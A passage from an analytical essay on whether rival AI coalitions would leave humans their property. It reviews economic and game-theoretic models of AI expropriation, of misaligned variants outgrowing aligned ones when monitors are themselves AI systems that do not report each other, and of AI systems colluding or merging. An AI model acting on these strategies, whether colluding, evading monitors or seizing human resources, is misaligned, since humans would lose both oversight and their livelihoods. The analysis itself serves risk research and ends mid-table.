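In the AXRP interview, Filan took the comparison with animals further. A pig can't understand a land title, but it plainly doesn't want to die, and humans kill it anyway. Assadi replied that animals don't observe a rule against killing either, since wild hogs and cattle sometimes kill people. But as Filan noted, the argument didn't depend on how the victim behaves. AI systems were supposed to spare humans because they feared what stronger systems might do to them, and humans could reason the same way about pigs. Assadi granted that humans don't, and he thought this was because most people have never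 considered that something might overtake them, whereas AI systems couldn't avoid the thought.

People who work on AI risk have considered that AI systems might overtake humans. Filan's impression is that they are more likely than the general population to be vegetarian, but that most are not. This is one person's impression of a small and unusual group, and many of its members may doubt that an AI system would care what they ate. Still, it suggests that expecting to be overtaken does not by itself make people protect less powerful creatures.

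Assadi also draws on human conquests, arguing that conquerors have rarely taken everything. The Spanish made members of the Aztec royal family into nobles, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. The Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai proposed taxing them instead. Assadi's closest example of a rational total expropriation is the British colonisation of Tasmania, which destroyed most of the Aboriginal population. He attributes it to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared legal system or any authority the British could negotiate with.

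Most of these conquered people were useful, unlike the teacher. The Aztec nobles made Mexico easier to run, and the Chinese could pay taxes.

The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi. President Jefferson wanted them to take up modern farming, which needed perhaps a tenth of their land, and to give up the rest in partly coerced sales. Many of them did take up farming, but Andrew Jackson's government later removed them to Oklahoma. Assadi calls the removal irrational as well as unjust, because tribes further west learned not to trust the United States and fought harder. But by 1832 the Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and a Supreme Court judgment in their favour. They had joined the settlers' legal system about as fully as they could. That same year, Georgia gave their land to white residents by lottery and enforced the winners' titles like any others. This may have made later wars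 harder for the United States, but there is no sign that white Georgians came to fear for their own farms.

Filan also worried that a run of thefts might begin even if no AI system found it rational to rob humans, because each might have a 0.5 percent chance of doing it anyway. With 200 such systems acting independently, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 percent, and once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and answered that the AI systems might police one another, which is premise 4 again.

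When asked, he put the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement at about 5 to 10 percent if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. He also expects wars and revolutions to continue and some people to lose their property in them, so the teacher could lose her house even in a future he would count as a success.

### Property for AI systems only

The dispute is over whether AI systems could restrict property rights to themselves and trust that restriction to last. Assadi lists this among the alternatives his argument has to rule out. He says most ways of dividing the world into two groups never lead to war, and asks why the sides would be AI systems and humans rather than mixed groups or, later, rival groups of AI systems. He concedes that denying AI systems all rights could make the division between AI systems and humans matter, as slavery did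 for the division in Haiti, where Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French in 1804.

But rivals can use the same line without joining forces. A, B and C could each follow a rule that only AI systems can own land. Each could then take small amounts of land from humans without giving the others reason to fear for their own titles, as long as none took enough to upset the balance of power.

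Such a rule could also be fully impersonal within the class it covered. The coalitions might agree that any AI system on a public register can own property, and that the courts will enforce the weakest system's claims just as they enforce the strongest's. The rule could cover a billion systems. Even if no human owned anything, those systems could all trade with strangers and invest for the long term, which is everything Assadi wants from property.

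Leaving humans out would weaken the rule only if the members doubted that the boundary would stay where it was. Assadi discusses Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who wrote "First they came". Niemöller supported Hitler at first and did not object to discrimination against people he considered Jews. He had expected the boundary to stay where it was, and he turned against the government when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. The noble families of Poland-Lithuania trusted for centuries that their boundary would hold, and they were right, at least about serfdom. Whether an AI system would be more like Niemöller or the nobles depends largely on the cases near the boundary.

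### Obsolete systems, uploaded people and AI trustees

Assadi's argument relies mostly on obsolete AI systems. Like the teacher, such a system owns things and produces nothing, so it should worry if a coalition robs humans for being useless. But the coalitions could reassure it with a rule that AI systems keep their property after they become obsolete. Each new generation would have a reason to follow the rule, because it would eventually need the same treatment from its successors. The rule would not have to cover humans, because an AI system that expects to become obsolete needs it to protect only obsolete AI systems.

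An old AI system might still want more reassurance than a rule could give. If the strong coalitions respected even humans, who could do nothing to stop them, they would probably respect an old AI system too. Sparing humans would then be a useful signal, and coalitions would give up little to send it if humans owned little. But a signal that requires little sacrifice is not very informative. A coalition that leaves alone people who own 1 percent of the world has not shown that it would leave alone a retired system that owned 10 percent.

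People who had uploaded themselves, so that a working copy of their brain ran on a computer, would be hard to classify. Filan said he would count such a copy as human, and Assadi thought it could do much of what an AI system can. If the coalitions' rule covered every mind that ran on a computer, the teacher could qualify by uploading herself, and she would want to keep her house. If the rule excluded minds of human origin, the coalitions would need a test of origin. They would have to decide whether to exclude a woman with half her brain replaced, or an AI system built partly from brain scans, and any system with some human ancestry might oppose the test.

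Lawmakers have drawn sharp lines through mixed populations before. In 1662, Virginia decided that a child would be enslaved or free according to the mother's status, regardless of the father's. The law didn't need two clearly separate groups because it supplied a rule for sorting people. Doubt about where a boundary lies also mainly helps those close to it, and a retired teacher with an ordinary brain would be far from it.

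Property that AI systems manage for humans seems at first to be a bigger obstacle. Suppose an AI fund manager belonging to coalition B manages the teacher's pension, and has lent some of it to one of A's factories and insured the rest with C. If the coalitions cancelled all human ownership, they would have to settle who owned the loan and who could claim on the insurance. They might decide the gain was not worth the dispute.

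The manager could offer them a simple solution. It would keep the fund and stop paying the teacher, and the loan and the insurance would continue as before. If the manager looks after 100 for a fee of 1 a year, a rule that only AI systems can own property would make it the owner of the 100. AI systems that hold property for humans might therefore be among the strongest supporters of such a rule.

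Separating human property from AI property would be most disruptive early on, while humans and AI systems owned companies together and many AI systems still depended on human customers. Assadi places his hopes in this period. He thinks expropriation is more likely if a separate and very powerful society of AI systems suddenly meets human society than if many kinds of AI system gradually join mixed organisations. But these organisations may not stay mixed, and as humans do less, the coalitions could separate human property from their own with less and less disruption. By then humans might own so little that taking it would hardly be worth any risk, so the shared-rules argument could still hold, but only if the coalitions continued to see some risk in taking it.

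### How current language models treat humans

Researchers have tested whether language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, favour other AI systems over humans when they make a choice. This is a narrower question than how AI coalitions would decide who may own property, which nobody can yet observe.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked models to choose between items that differed only in whether a person or a language model had written the description. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same five models wrote descriptions and made the choices, seeing each pair in both orders. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the study's public records. Every model chose the products GPT-4 had described between 77 and 95 percent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 percent of the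 time.

The models did not know who had written which description, so they were reacting to style. They may sometimes have had good reason to. In *AI-AI Bias*, an earlier version of the study, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) found that human judges also preferred GPT-4's summaries of scientific papers, choosing them 60 percent of the time. The researchers therefore called the result for papers inconclusive, but considered the result for products a clear case of discrimination. The judges were a small group of research assistants rather than real shoppers. The models were also inconsistent, and in the runs where Żatuchin could check, the order of the two descriptions typically decided about 40 percent of a model's choices.

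If models favoured only text by the same model, their bias would divide AI systems from one another as much as from humans. Żatuchin found little evidence of this. A model chose its own descriptions only about 2 percentage points more often than the other results would predict, which could easily be due to chance. The study would very probably have detected a difference of 5 points, but could have missed one of 3 or less. Hiring may be different, because according to the University of Maryland's Smith School (2026), Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* that a model screening job applications may systematically prefer résumés it generated.

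A preference for machine-written prose doesn't separate humans from AI systems very well either. Laurito and colleagues expect it to benefit humans who use a language model as well as AI agents, at the expense of everyone else. The teacher could benefit too by having a chatbot write her letters. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) reports a bias that has even less to do with owners. Models predicted a salary about 10 percent higher when only the job title was changed to one related to AI. A model can overrate careers in AI without favouring AI systems over people.

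*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes a more direct test, because the agents are told whom they are dealing with. It uses 64 AI agents playing students at the same school. In one version, the experimenters split the agents at random into two groups. In the second, they put all 64 in one group and tell them that everyone in the other group is human. An agent then picks one of 13 ways to divide rewards between two recipients, and consistently choosing options toward one end of the range indicates favouritism. The paper's title calls the bias "belief-dependent", so a result obtained with one description of humans may not hold for another.

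The models in Laurito and colleagues' study are also at least two generations old. Newer ones might do better or worse, but a preference between two advertisements would still be weak evidence about property. A closer test of the shared-rules argument would be to have AI agents trade with one another over many rounds, show them one agent robbing a human and another robbing an AI system, and measure how much their trust in each robber fell. If they avoided only the agent that had robbed an AI system, Yudkowsky and Soares's point about the hen's eggs would hold, at least for those agents.

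## Would rival AI systems gain anything by keeping or defending humans?

Even AI systems that would still trust a coalition after it robbed humans might want humans to keep living and working. B and C would have a straightforward reason to punish A for taking the teacher's house, as they do under premise 4, if they lost something when A robbed people. Economists and philosophers have modeled how much humans would have to supply before robbing them became a bad idea.

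### A superintelligence that wants zinc

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, offers the most hopeful of these models. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, which is far more capable than any human and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which humans own and which it can either buy or steal. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than they would from the theft itself, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then assumes that people can't punish theft and considers three situations, each worse for humans than the one before.

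In the mildest, people can flee to the territory of a rival AI and take some of their capacity to produce zinc with them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that miners under coalition A produce 10 units this year. A can take all 10, or it can take 6 every year and leave the miners enough to make staying worthwhile. If it takes everything, many of them leave for B's territory, and A gets only 2 a year from then on. With δ again standing for the value of next year's income relative to this year's, A does better to take 6 as long as

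6 / (1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 2δ / (1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/2.

Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which rival AI systems attract people by taking less from them. The rivalry protects the miners by giving them somewhere to go, though B never punishes A. B has a reason to treat them tolerably because they will produce zinc there. The retired teacher would bring no production with her, and A would lose nothing by driving her out because the land it wants would stay behind.

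In the next situation, people cannot leave, because the AI systems collude or because one is much stronger than the rest. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler who securely controls a country has an "encompassing interest" in its output. If the AI takes everything this year, people have little reason to produce next year, so a patient AI taxes them instead. Thompson expects the AI to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It might commit to a fixed tax rate so that people would invest more and produce more for it to tax.

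This works only if humans keep producing zinc year after year. Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why so capable an AI would not mine the zinc itself. The AI might be better than humans at mining, but its computing power could be worth more to it on other work, such as engineering for interstellar travel. The protection also needs no balance of power, since it comes from a single AI's interest in what it expects to collect.

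Thompson accepts that such an AI might enslave people, but argues that self-interest would limit its cruelty, because it would still feed and educate them and give them medical care if this raised the value of what it could extract. History suggests that self-interest would not protect people who can no longer work. Some slave owners in Maryland turned out old or infirm slaves once they gained nothing from keeping them, and these people died of want or became a burden on others. In 1752 Maryland responded by forbidding owners to free slaves who were over 50 or unable to support themselves.

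Humans' prospects are worst when an AI has only one chance to take what they have. Thompson's example is a world with many AI systems, none of which securely controls the humans' zinc. An AI that expects a rival to have the zinc next year has no reason to leave any behind. Rivalry can therefore make an AI more careful with the people it rules if they can leave, or less careful if it may soon lose them to a competitor.

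Even then, people can respond by producing only enough to live on. The AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it may pay in advance. If trading is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring humans is worth 8, it will pay in advance as long as it values zinc delivered later at 80 percent or more of zinc delivered now. Thompson adapts this argument from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. For it to work, people must be able to produce something valuable and be able to refuse. Thompson also assumes that people living at subsistence own too little to be worth robbing. That does not hold for the teacher, because her land is there whether she works or not.

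Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI has no patience. But in all three situations, people also produce something the AI wants. He briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans and has no interest in their resources. He argues that it would have little reason to steal, and that if its activities harmed people, they might pay it to stop. But it is hard to see what they could pay with if the AI needs nothing they have. The teacher's case fits neither kind of AI he describes, because A has no use for human work but wants human land.

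### Jobs that would still be worth giving to humans

Thompson's argument depends heavily on comparative advantage, and *AI Rights for Human Safety* examines how long that advantage could last. In it, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, faster than her accountant, but she would lose $500 of billing. The accountant charges $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant.

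The lawyer is short of time, but an AI system can copy itself and work in parallel, so it is more likely to run short of computer chips or energy. If it runs short of chips, it could pay people in food, energy or medicine to maintain its servers, and save its own computing power for more valuable work, because people don't need advanced chips to live. If it runs short of energy, it would have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark", as Salib and Goldstein put it, because people need energy to live and the AI could do the same work with less.

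More capable AI systems could ease an energy shortage, for example by building working fusion reactors, and chips might then become the scarce resource again. Even if AI systems didn't want human labour, they could buy land and other property from humans rather than fight for it, because a war would destroy some of the property. But they would no longer have that reason for peace once they had bought what they wanted.

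If human work kept its value, the teacher might be reasonably safe even if she did none herself. B might protect her town because B's technicians lived there, and her relatives might support her out of their wages. Her safety would be a byproduct of B's interests, but it would depend on the leverage of the people around her.

Salib and Goldstein divide AI systems into low, moderate and high power, and they limit their case for trade to moderate power, a wide range around human ability. A high-power system could reliably defeat humanity. It might not need anything from humans or run any risk by attacking them, so giving it rights would make no difference. Their case for trade therefore leaves out worlds like the teacher's. They expect that an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach this point, and if they are right, her world may be a long way off. Their model also has only two players,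 humans and AIs, so it cannot show whether B would defend humans against A.

### How much an AI has to need from humans

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, addresses the same question quantitatively. He treats humans and AI as two parties dividing the world's resources, and asks when humans would end up at least as well off as they were before AI. He claims that people who expect both sides to benefit are implicitly using this standard, but not that the standard is fair.

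Three quantities matter most. The human share is the fraction of resources that humans get. The AI's independence is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human cooperation, ranging from 0 if it can do nothing alone to 1 if it doesn't need humans. The AI's loss from conflict is the output it would lose if bargaining with humans broke down, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the world's resources and full cooperation.

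If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, humans need only a tenth of them to be as well off as they were before AI, when they had all of them. Suppose the AI could produce 100 units with all the resources and human help. If its independence, the fraction of that output it could produce without human help, is 0.8, it can produce 80 units alone. Leaving humans a tenth of the resources in return for their help gives it 90, so it gains from the deal even if it cares nothing for them. If its independence is 0.95, it can produce 95 units alone, so it would give up at most a twentieth of the resources and would refuse the same deal. Exchange alone can therefore secure humans the tenth they need only while independence is below 0.9.

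This limit depends on whether the AI still needs humans, not on how capable it is, because greater capability increases what it produces with them and without them by the same proportion.

Even well below the limit, humans might also do badly, because an AI with strong bargaining power could pay them only enough to keep them working. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In 62 percent of them, some division would leave both sides better off than they would be without each other, but bargaining produced such a division in only 37 percent. These figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

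When humans no longer add anything, they can still keep their share if taking it would be costly. The AI's need for humans and its cost of conflict add up, so for an AI that does not care about humans, the condition is

(1 − independence) + cost of conflict > share humans need.

Conflict must destroy more than 5 percent of the AI's potential output at an independence of 0.95, and more than 10 percent at full independence. Mohseni no longer calls this a mutualism, the biological term for a relationship that benefits both partners, because the AI would be better off if humans did not exist.

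A fixed threat deters an AI less as the AI's output grows. A weapon that would destroy 15 units of output deters an AI that could produce 100, but if the AI grows until it could produce 1,000, the same weapon threatens only 1.5 percent of its output. Salib and Goldstein suggest an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems attacked. This threat might stay effective for longer because the damage would grow with the AI's reliance on chips. Humans could live without those chips fairly easily. But the system would have to survive in a world where AI systems run the factories.

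### More bidders for the same work

Mohseni finds that rivalry among AI systems improves the terms humans could get, but only up to the value of what humans still add. Suppose two AI systems each want human help, humans can work with only one of them, and each system has an independence of 0.95. If one offers humans 2 percent of the resources, the other can offer 3 percent, and the bidding continues until it reaches 5 percent, where the winner does no better than the loser. Ten bidders would also stop at 5 percent. If independence reaches 1, humans add nothing, so none of the systems offers them anything.

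Horses on American farms are a rough parallel, which Mohseni mentions for a related purpose. While millions of farmers needed horses, competition among them supported the price of a good one. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s, but about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them. Having many independent owners did not help the horses, because the owners had all stopped needing them for the same reason. Numbers later recovered somewhat as people kept horses for riding and pleasure, which is closer to care than to exchange.

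Humans can also compete with each other. If several groups can supply the same thing, the AI can buy from whichever asks for least, and Mohseni shows that the price falls until each group gets only what it would have had without a deal. People keep their leverage if they control something nobody else can supply. In his example, 5 percent of humanity controls an input such as computing. That group stays above its pre-AI position until the AI's independence reaches about 0.92, even though the AI doesn't care about the group's welfare. Everyone else needs the AI's goodwill at a much lower level of independence, although this gap comes from his assumptions that they bargain from a weaker position and would suffer more in a conflict. Humans could therefore be doing well on average while some people outside the group are worse off than before.

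### Who would make A pay?

For an AI that needs nothing, the only condition is that conflict must leave it worse off. Anyone could bring that about, and if humans can't, B and C might. Mohseni considers this possibility when he discusses the hope that law will protect humans. He argues that once humans have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI, "whose care for humans matters", or a constraint built into the AI itself. In either case, he thinks, humans are depending on somebody's values again.

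His answer doesn't address the enforcer that premise 4 relies on. Even if B doesn't care about humans, it might punish A because A's gains would threaten B, or because A has broken a rule that B's own security depends on. The model doesn't rule this out, since it doesn't include fighting or alliances between A and B. But it gives an idea of how large the threat has to be.

Suppose humans hold property worth 10 units that AI system A could seize. Systems B and C could respond by cutting off trade with A, which would make A lose 12 units and B and C lose 2 each. A would then lose more than it gained, so the threat is large enough to deter A if A believes it. But if A seized the property anyway, B and C would have to lose 4 units between them to protect property that brings them nothing. They might still do it to preserve a pact that they need for other reasons, or to stop A from becoming too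 strong, unless A shared the seized property with them. Otherwise, each would prefer to keep trading.

The teacher could live safely for a long time if A believed the threat. But in the model, A has no reason to believe it once humans supply nothing that B and C would miss.

### Would systems that spare humans be outgrown?

Developers copy, alter and retire AI systems, so the mix of motives among them can change. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition among companies and armed forces will favour selfish systems. He imagines some companies telling an AI not to break the law, and less responsible ones telling it not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of AI has more options, so it will tend to do better. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, he expects less altruistic ones from other developers to outcompete them.

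Mohseni turns this idea into a formula, assuming that each variant of AI grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned variant leaves humans a share of its resources, and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with some probability and take part of its resources. The expected sanction is the probability of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty. Misaligned variants spread if the expected sanction is smaller than the share aligned variants leave humans.

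For example, suppose aligned variants leave humans 5 percent of their resources, and monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 20 percent of those variants' resources. The expected sanction is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percent. Aligned variants keep 95 units out of 100 and misaligned ones keep 90 on average, so the misaligned ones become rarer.

The outcome is less certain if the monitors are AI systems drawn from the same population, because misaligned ones do not report each other. Detection then falls as misaligned variants become more common. If they make up 30 percent of the population, monitors catch only 35 percent of them, and the expected sanction is 7 percent, which is still enough. If they make up 60 percent, the expected sanction is only 4 percent, and they now grow faster than the aligned variants. The tipping point lies at

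1 − (human share) / (penalty × detection) = 1 − 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.5.

Misaligned variants die out if fewer than half of the monitors are corrupt and take over if more than half are. If aligned variants left humans a share of only 1 percent, this tipping point would rise to 90 percent. If they left humans 12 percent, there would be no tipping point, because even honest monitors could not remove the advantage of being misaligned. A small human share would therefore be easier to protect through an order among AI systems than a large one.

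The calculation applies to A, B and C even if none of them cares about humans. A coalition that respects the teacher's property only because of a pact also leaves some resources unused, and another coalition might take them. In the model, such a coalition grows the same way an aligned one does.

Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the AI population, but in the teacher's world nobody outside it would be strong enough. One institution Hendrycks considers is an "AI Leviathan", which recalls Thomas Hobbes's sovereign, who is powerful enough to keep everyone else at peace. A Leviathan made up of AI systems would face the same tipping point, because its honesty would depend on which variants had spread among its members.

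The model also assumes that monitoring uses no resources, which makes it too optimistic. Suppose monitoring uses 2 units out of 100. Systems that spare humans and monitor others keep 93, while systems that spare humans but leave the monitoring to others keep 95, so the second kind spreads at the expense of the first. Once fewer than half of all systems are monitoring, the expected sanction falls below 5 percent and misaligned variants can spread. The systems could prevent this by also punishing those that fail to monitor, but some of them would have to do that work too.

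However, selection might take a very long time if keeping humans takes few resources. Suppose a misaligned variant keeps everything and grows by 10 percent a year, another leaves 5 percent to humans and grows by 9.5 percent, and nobody punishes either. If the misaligned variant starts with 1 percent of all resources, it would need about a thousand years to reach half. It would need about 180 years if the economy doubled every year instead. Hendrycks expects millions or billions of AI generations within a human lifetime, but being able to copy software quickly does not by itself make factories quick to build. Selection would be much faster if misaligned systems had other advantages, such as a willingness to cheat rivals, or if developers replaced whole populations of AI systems at once.

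### One coalition that cares

A more hopeful idea is that humans might need only a few AI systems on their side. According to Mohseni, the 2025 paper *AI survival stories: Responses to critics*, by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, suggests that one well-aligned AI could be enough. Mohseni disagrees because care for humans is what economists call a public good. If several AI systems want humans to do well, help from any one of them satisfies them all, so each would rather let another provide it.

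He shows that in equilibrium an AI gives something only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has. The AIs that care most therefore give the most. If AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, the ones that care most also grow the slowest.

Suppose C cares about humans and gives them a third of what it produces, while A and B give nothing. At the start, C has 31 percent of the world's resources, so humans get a little over 10 percent of the world's output. If A and B grow by 10 percent a year and C grows by 6.7 percent, C's share falls to about 9 percent after 50 years, and humans get about 3 percent. C could give humans a larger fraction to make up the difference, but its share would then shrink faster.

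Mohseni's general result is that if even one AI with resources cares too little about humans, the human share eventually drops to or below the level that matches life before AI. This does not imply that humans end up with nothing. If all the AI systems care equally, the share need not fall at all.

The result also depends on C being able to help humans only by giving to them. At shares of 36, 33 and 31 percent, C's support would let either A or B outweigh the other. C could therefore refuse to ally with anyone who robs humans, or demand that its allies contribute. A single caring coalition might protect humans fairly well this way, as long as its support could decide a conflict. The teacher's safety would then depend on C's goodwill and on the leverage that the balance of power gives it. If C cared about humans but was too weak to tip the balance, she would again depend on its gifts.

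### Goals that can be satisfied

Mohseni says that he assumes, rather than proves, that AI systems will become more independent as they become more capable, that humans will become less able to hurt them, and that the AI systems will bargain from a stronger position. If new kinds of work keep appearing for humans, AI systems might continue to depend on them. An AI that needs nothing from humans might also leave them alone if it can get what it wants elsewhere. Mohseni accepts that humans would then keep what they had even if bargaining failed.

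In his model, alignment is the weight, from 0 to 1, that an AI places on human welfare rather than on its own goal. His most demanding conclusion is that the weight needed for both sides to benefit approaches 1 as the AI grows more capable. This rests on a premise he calls insatiable goals, under which an additional unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to the AI, compared with its value to humans, as the AI's capability grows. When the AI is fully independent and humans need a tenth of the resources, an AI that could get 10 units of its goal from all the world's resources must place a weight of at least 0.61 on human welfare. One that could get 1,000 units must place a weight of at least 0.994, because leaving humans the same tenth means giving up a hundred times as much of its goal. The exact figures depend on the units chosen, but the required weight approaches 1 in any units.

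The requirement is much milder if the AI's goal does not grow with its capability. When the goal did grow, 42 percent of the combinations of assumptions Mohseni tried required a weight between 0.9 and 0.9999. When it did not, none required more than 0.9. Matthew Barnett has argued that satisfying humans who want only to consume would take few resources, so an AI with limited goals would have little reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees, but adds that many people would also want the power to correct the AI, which it would accept only if it cared about them to some degree.

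If coalition C wanted only a fixed number of paperclips, it might thus reach a point where it had no use for the teacher's land. But rivals could prevent it from reaching that point. If A and B kept growing after C had made all its paperclips, C would need more factories, power stations and weapons to stop them from taking what it had. It would then want her land for defence.

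## Would the AI systems remain rivals?

Under premise 1, coalitions A, B and C stay separate and close enough in strength to restrain one another. Human powers have often stayed this way for long periods, partly because a state cannot copy itself, read its rival's mind or fuse with it. AI systems might be able to do all three.

### How several powers could become one

One AI system might pull ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, consider it plausible that a single AI will make a breakthrough and use its head start to dominate every potential competitor, though they call this a hard question and do not claim that it must happen. Human powers have pulled ahead too, but they needed years to recruit and train people, who could hesitate or change sides. An AI system that found a better way to use its computers could apply the discovery on every machine it ran.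 B and C would then have much less time to notice and join forces than Britain had against Napoleon.

A system could also spread by copying itself. A human faction grows by recruiting people with ambitions of their own, and Madison relied on those ambitions to divide it. Copies of an AI system start with the same goals as the original, so they add strength without adding rivals. Their goals might diverge later if they had different experiences or competed for the same chips. That would support premise 1 only if the copies became willing to fight each other.

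Rival AI systems could also learn to trust each other completely. A government can't see whether another government intends to keep a treaty, so it spies, demands inspections and keeps troops near the border. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI systems might inspect each other's minds to check their honesty, or redesign themselves to be easier to check. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* objects that this is like saying humans could coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Inspecting minds this way would require far better interpretability, the ability to work out what a model is doing from its internals. Much more capable systems might develop that ability, but each would also have to know that the mind its rival had shown it was the one that controlled the rival's weapons.

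Finally, rivals might replace themselves with a joint successor. In a mailing-list post, *trade or merge?* (2008), the computer engineer Wei Dai compared AI systems to two corporations that want to cooperate. Corporations that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company loses more to employees and managers who pursue their own interests. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AI systems, because they could create a third AI to pursue the goals of both. Presumably they could build it without private interests that conflicted with its job.

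A joint successor could solve a problem that often prevents human rivals from making peace. Suppose AI systems A and B each hold 50 units of resources, a war between them would destroy 20, and A has a 60 percent chance of winning the remaining 80. On average, A can expect 48 units from war and B 32. Both would do better to divide the full 100 peacefully, for example with 58 for A and 42 for B. But once A has 58, it is stronger and may demand more, so B might prefer to fight now. If both hand everything to a successor that gives A's goals a weight of 58 and B's a weight of 42, neither keeps an army it could use to demand a larger share.

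The weights in such a bargain reflect what each party could have gained by fighting. The teacher could not have gained anything that way, so A and B have no reason to give her any weight unless one of them already cares about her. Humans could hardly join the negotiations either. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would be skilled enough to propose a trustworthy design for a joint successor, or to tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them.

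In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai describes merging as combining the systems' utility functions, or numerical rankings of possible outcomes. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* replies that AI systems increasingly seem unlikely to have explicit utility functions, in which case they may be no better able than humans to merge in this way. A and B could still build a successor without writing out their goals as formulas, but each would have to be sure that the successor would do what they had agreed, which is again difficult because minds are hard to inspect.

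Dai argues that if AI systems can merge easily, they will have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves, let alone the same laws that protect humans. He is responding to Robin Hanson's hope that humans could live on their investments under the robots' own law, and he concludes that work to preserve our legal institutions into the AI era would probably be futile. On this view, the teacher's problem is that the coalitions would not need a property rule at all, so the question of whom it covers would not arise.

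Dai also sees a problem for AI systems that are loyal to humans. A corrigible system, one that lets humans shut it down or change it, could probably not merge with a system that does not. If mergers make AI systems much stronger, corrigible systems will be at a disadvantage. For example, if C is corrigible and A and B are not, A and B could merge and have 69 percent of the power against C's 31.

This example also shows that premise 1 can fail long before all the coalitions merge. Any two that joined would dominate the third, so each would have reason to fear being left out and might hurry to find a partner or propose that all three merge. Human allies have the same temptation, but they keep separate armies and can break with each other later, as Octavian and Antony did. Coalitions that merged into a joint successor could not do this, because they would no longer exist as separate parties.

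### Why Drexler thinks AI systems need not collude

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) disputes the claim that highly capable AI systems will inevitably collude. He reprints the argument with comments from 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it around 1990.

He imagines humans putting questions to systems that are superhumanly good at answering them but may be untrustworthy. For example, they might ask one system to design a power station and five others, with different training, to look for hidden dangers in the design. If the first system has concealed a flaw, any of the five can expose it. The deception works only if all five keep quiet, even though they have different objectives and can't talk to each other.

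Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. They can also be applied to A, B and C, although he wasn't writing about anything like them:

| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | There are few | There are many | Three |
| A defector | The others can succeed anyway | One defector ruins it | Depends on the defector's strength |
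| Similarity | They share histories and objectives | They differ or have opposed objectives | Unknown |
| Communication | Any two can talk freely | Messages pass through limited channels | Free |
| Decisions | They deal repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decides once and sees little | Repeated and mostly visible |
| Knowledge of all this | Everyone shares it | They lack it | Probably shared |

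Humans set most of these conditions in Drexler's arrangement. They choose how to train each system, restrict what it learns and whom it can contact, and use a fixed model that does not remember earlier questions. They also act on what a critic reports. In the teacher's world, no human can keep A from talking to B. If C announced that A and B were planning to divide the teacher's street, it would make a difference only if somebody strong enough to stop them wanted to.

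Drexler therefore gives a good reason to reject the idea that capable systems always collude, but that reason assumes human designers are still in charge. The diversity those designers built into AI systems might outlast their control. If A, B and C descended from systems with opposed objectives, they might stay partly opposed for a long time, unless they saw a benefit in ending that opposition.

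### The Many Kings Problem

In *The Many Kings Problem* (2026), Yooin Song argues that rivalry among AI systems would be permanent and would save humanity. Song is an independent researcher in Seoul, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. It assumes that AI systems surpass humans at everything and that humans no longer control them. Song argues that humans would still survive because the AI factions "cannot reach the unanimity their own action would require".

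Song uses "kings" to mean powerful actors with no authority above them to settle their disputes. They disagree about where authority comes from, who may suspend the rules in an emergency, what the rules mean and who has the last word. More intelligence doesn't help, because evidence can't answer these questions and smarter factions only argue their positions better. Systems with different designs and training also differ about what counts as a good argument. Competition preserves the disagreement, because factions gain by holding some commitments that no evidence could change. A faction known to be immovable is a more reliable ally and harder to coerce.

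Song supports this with a result about collective judgment by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. Suppose the three coalitions vote on whether their pact protects humans, and all agree that it does so if humans count as owners and the pact forbids taking from owners:

| | Humans count as owners | The pact forbids taking from owners | The pact protects humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
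| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

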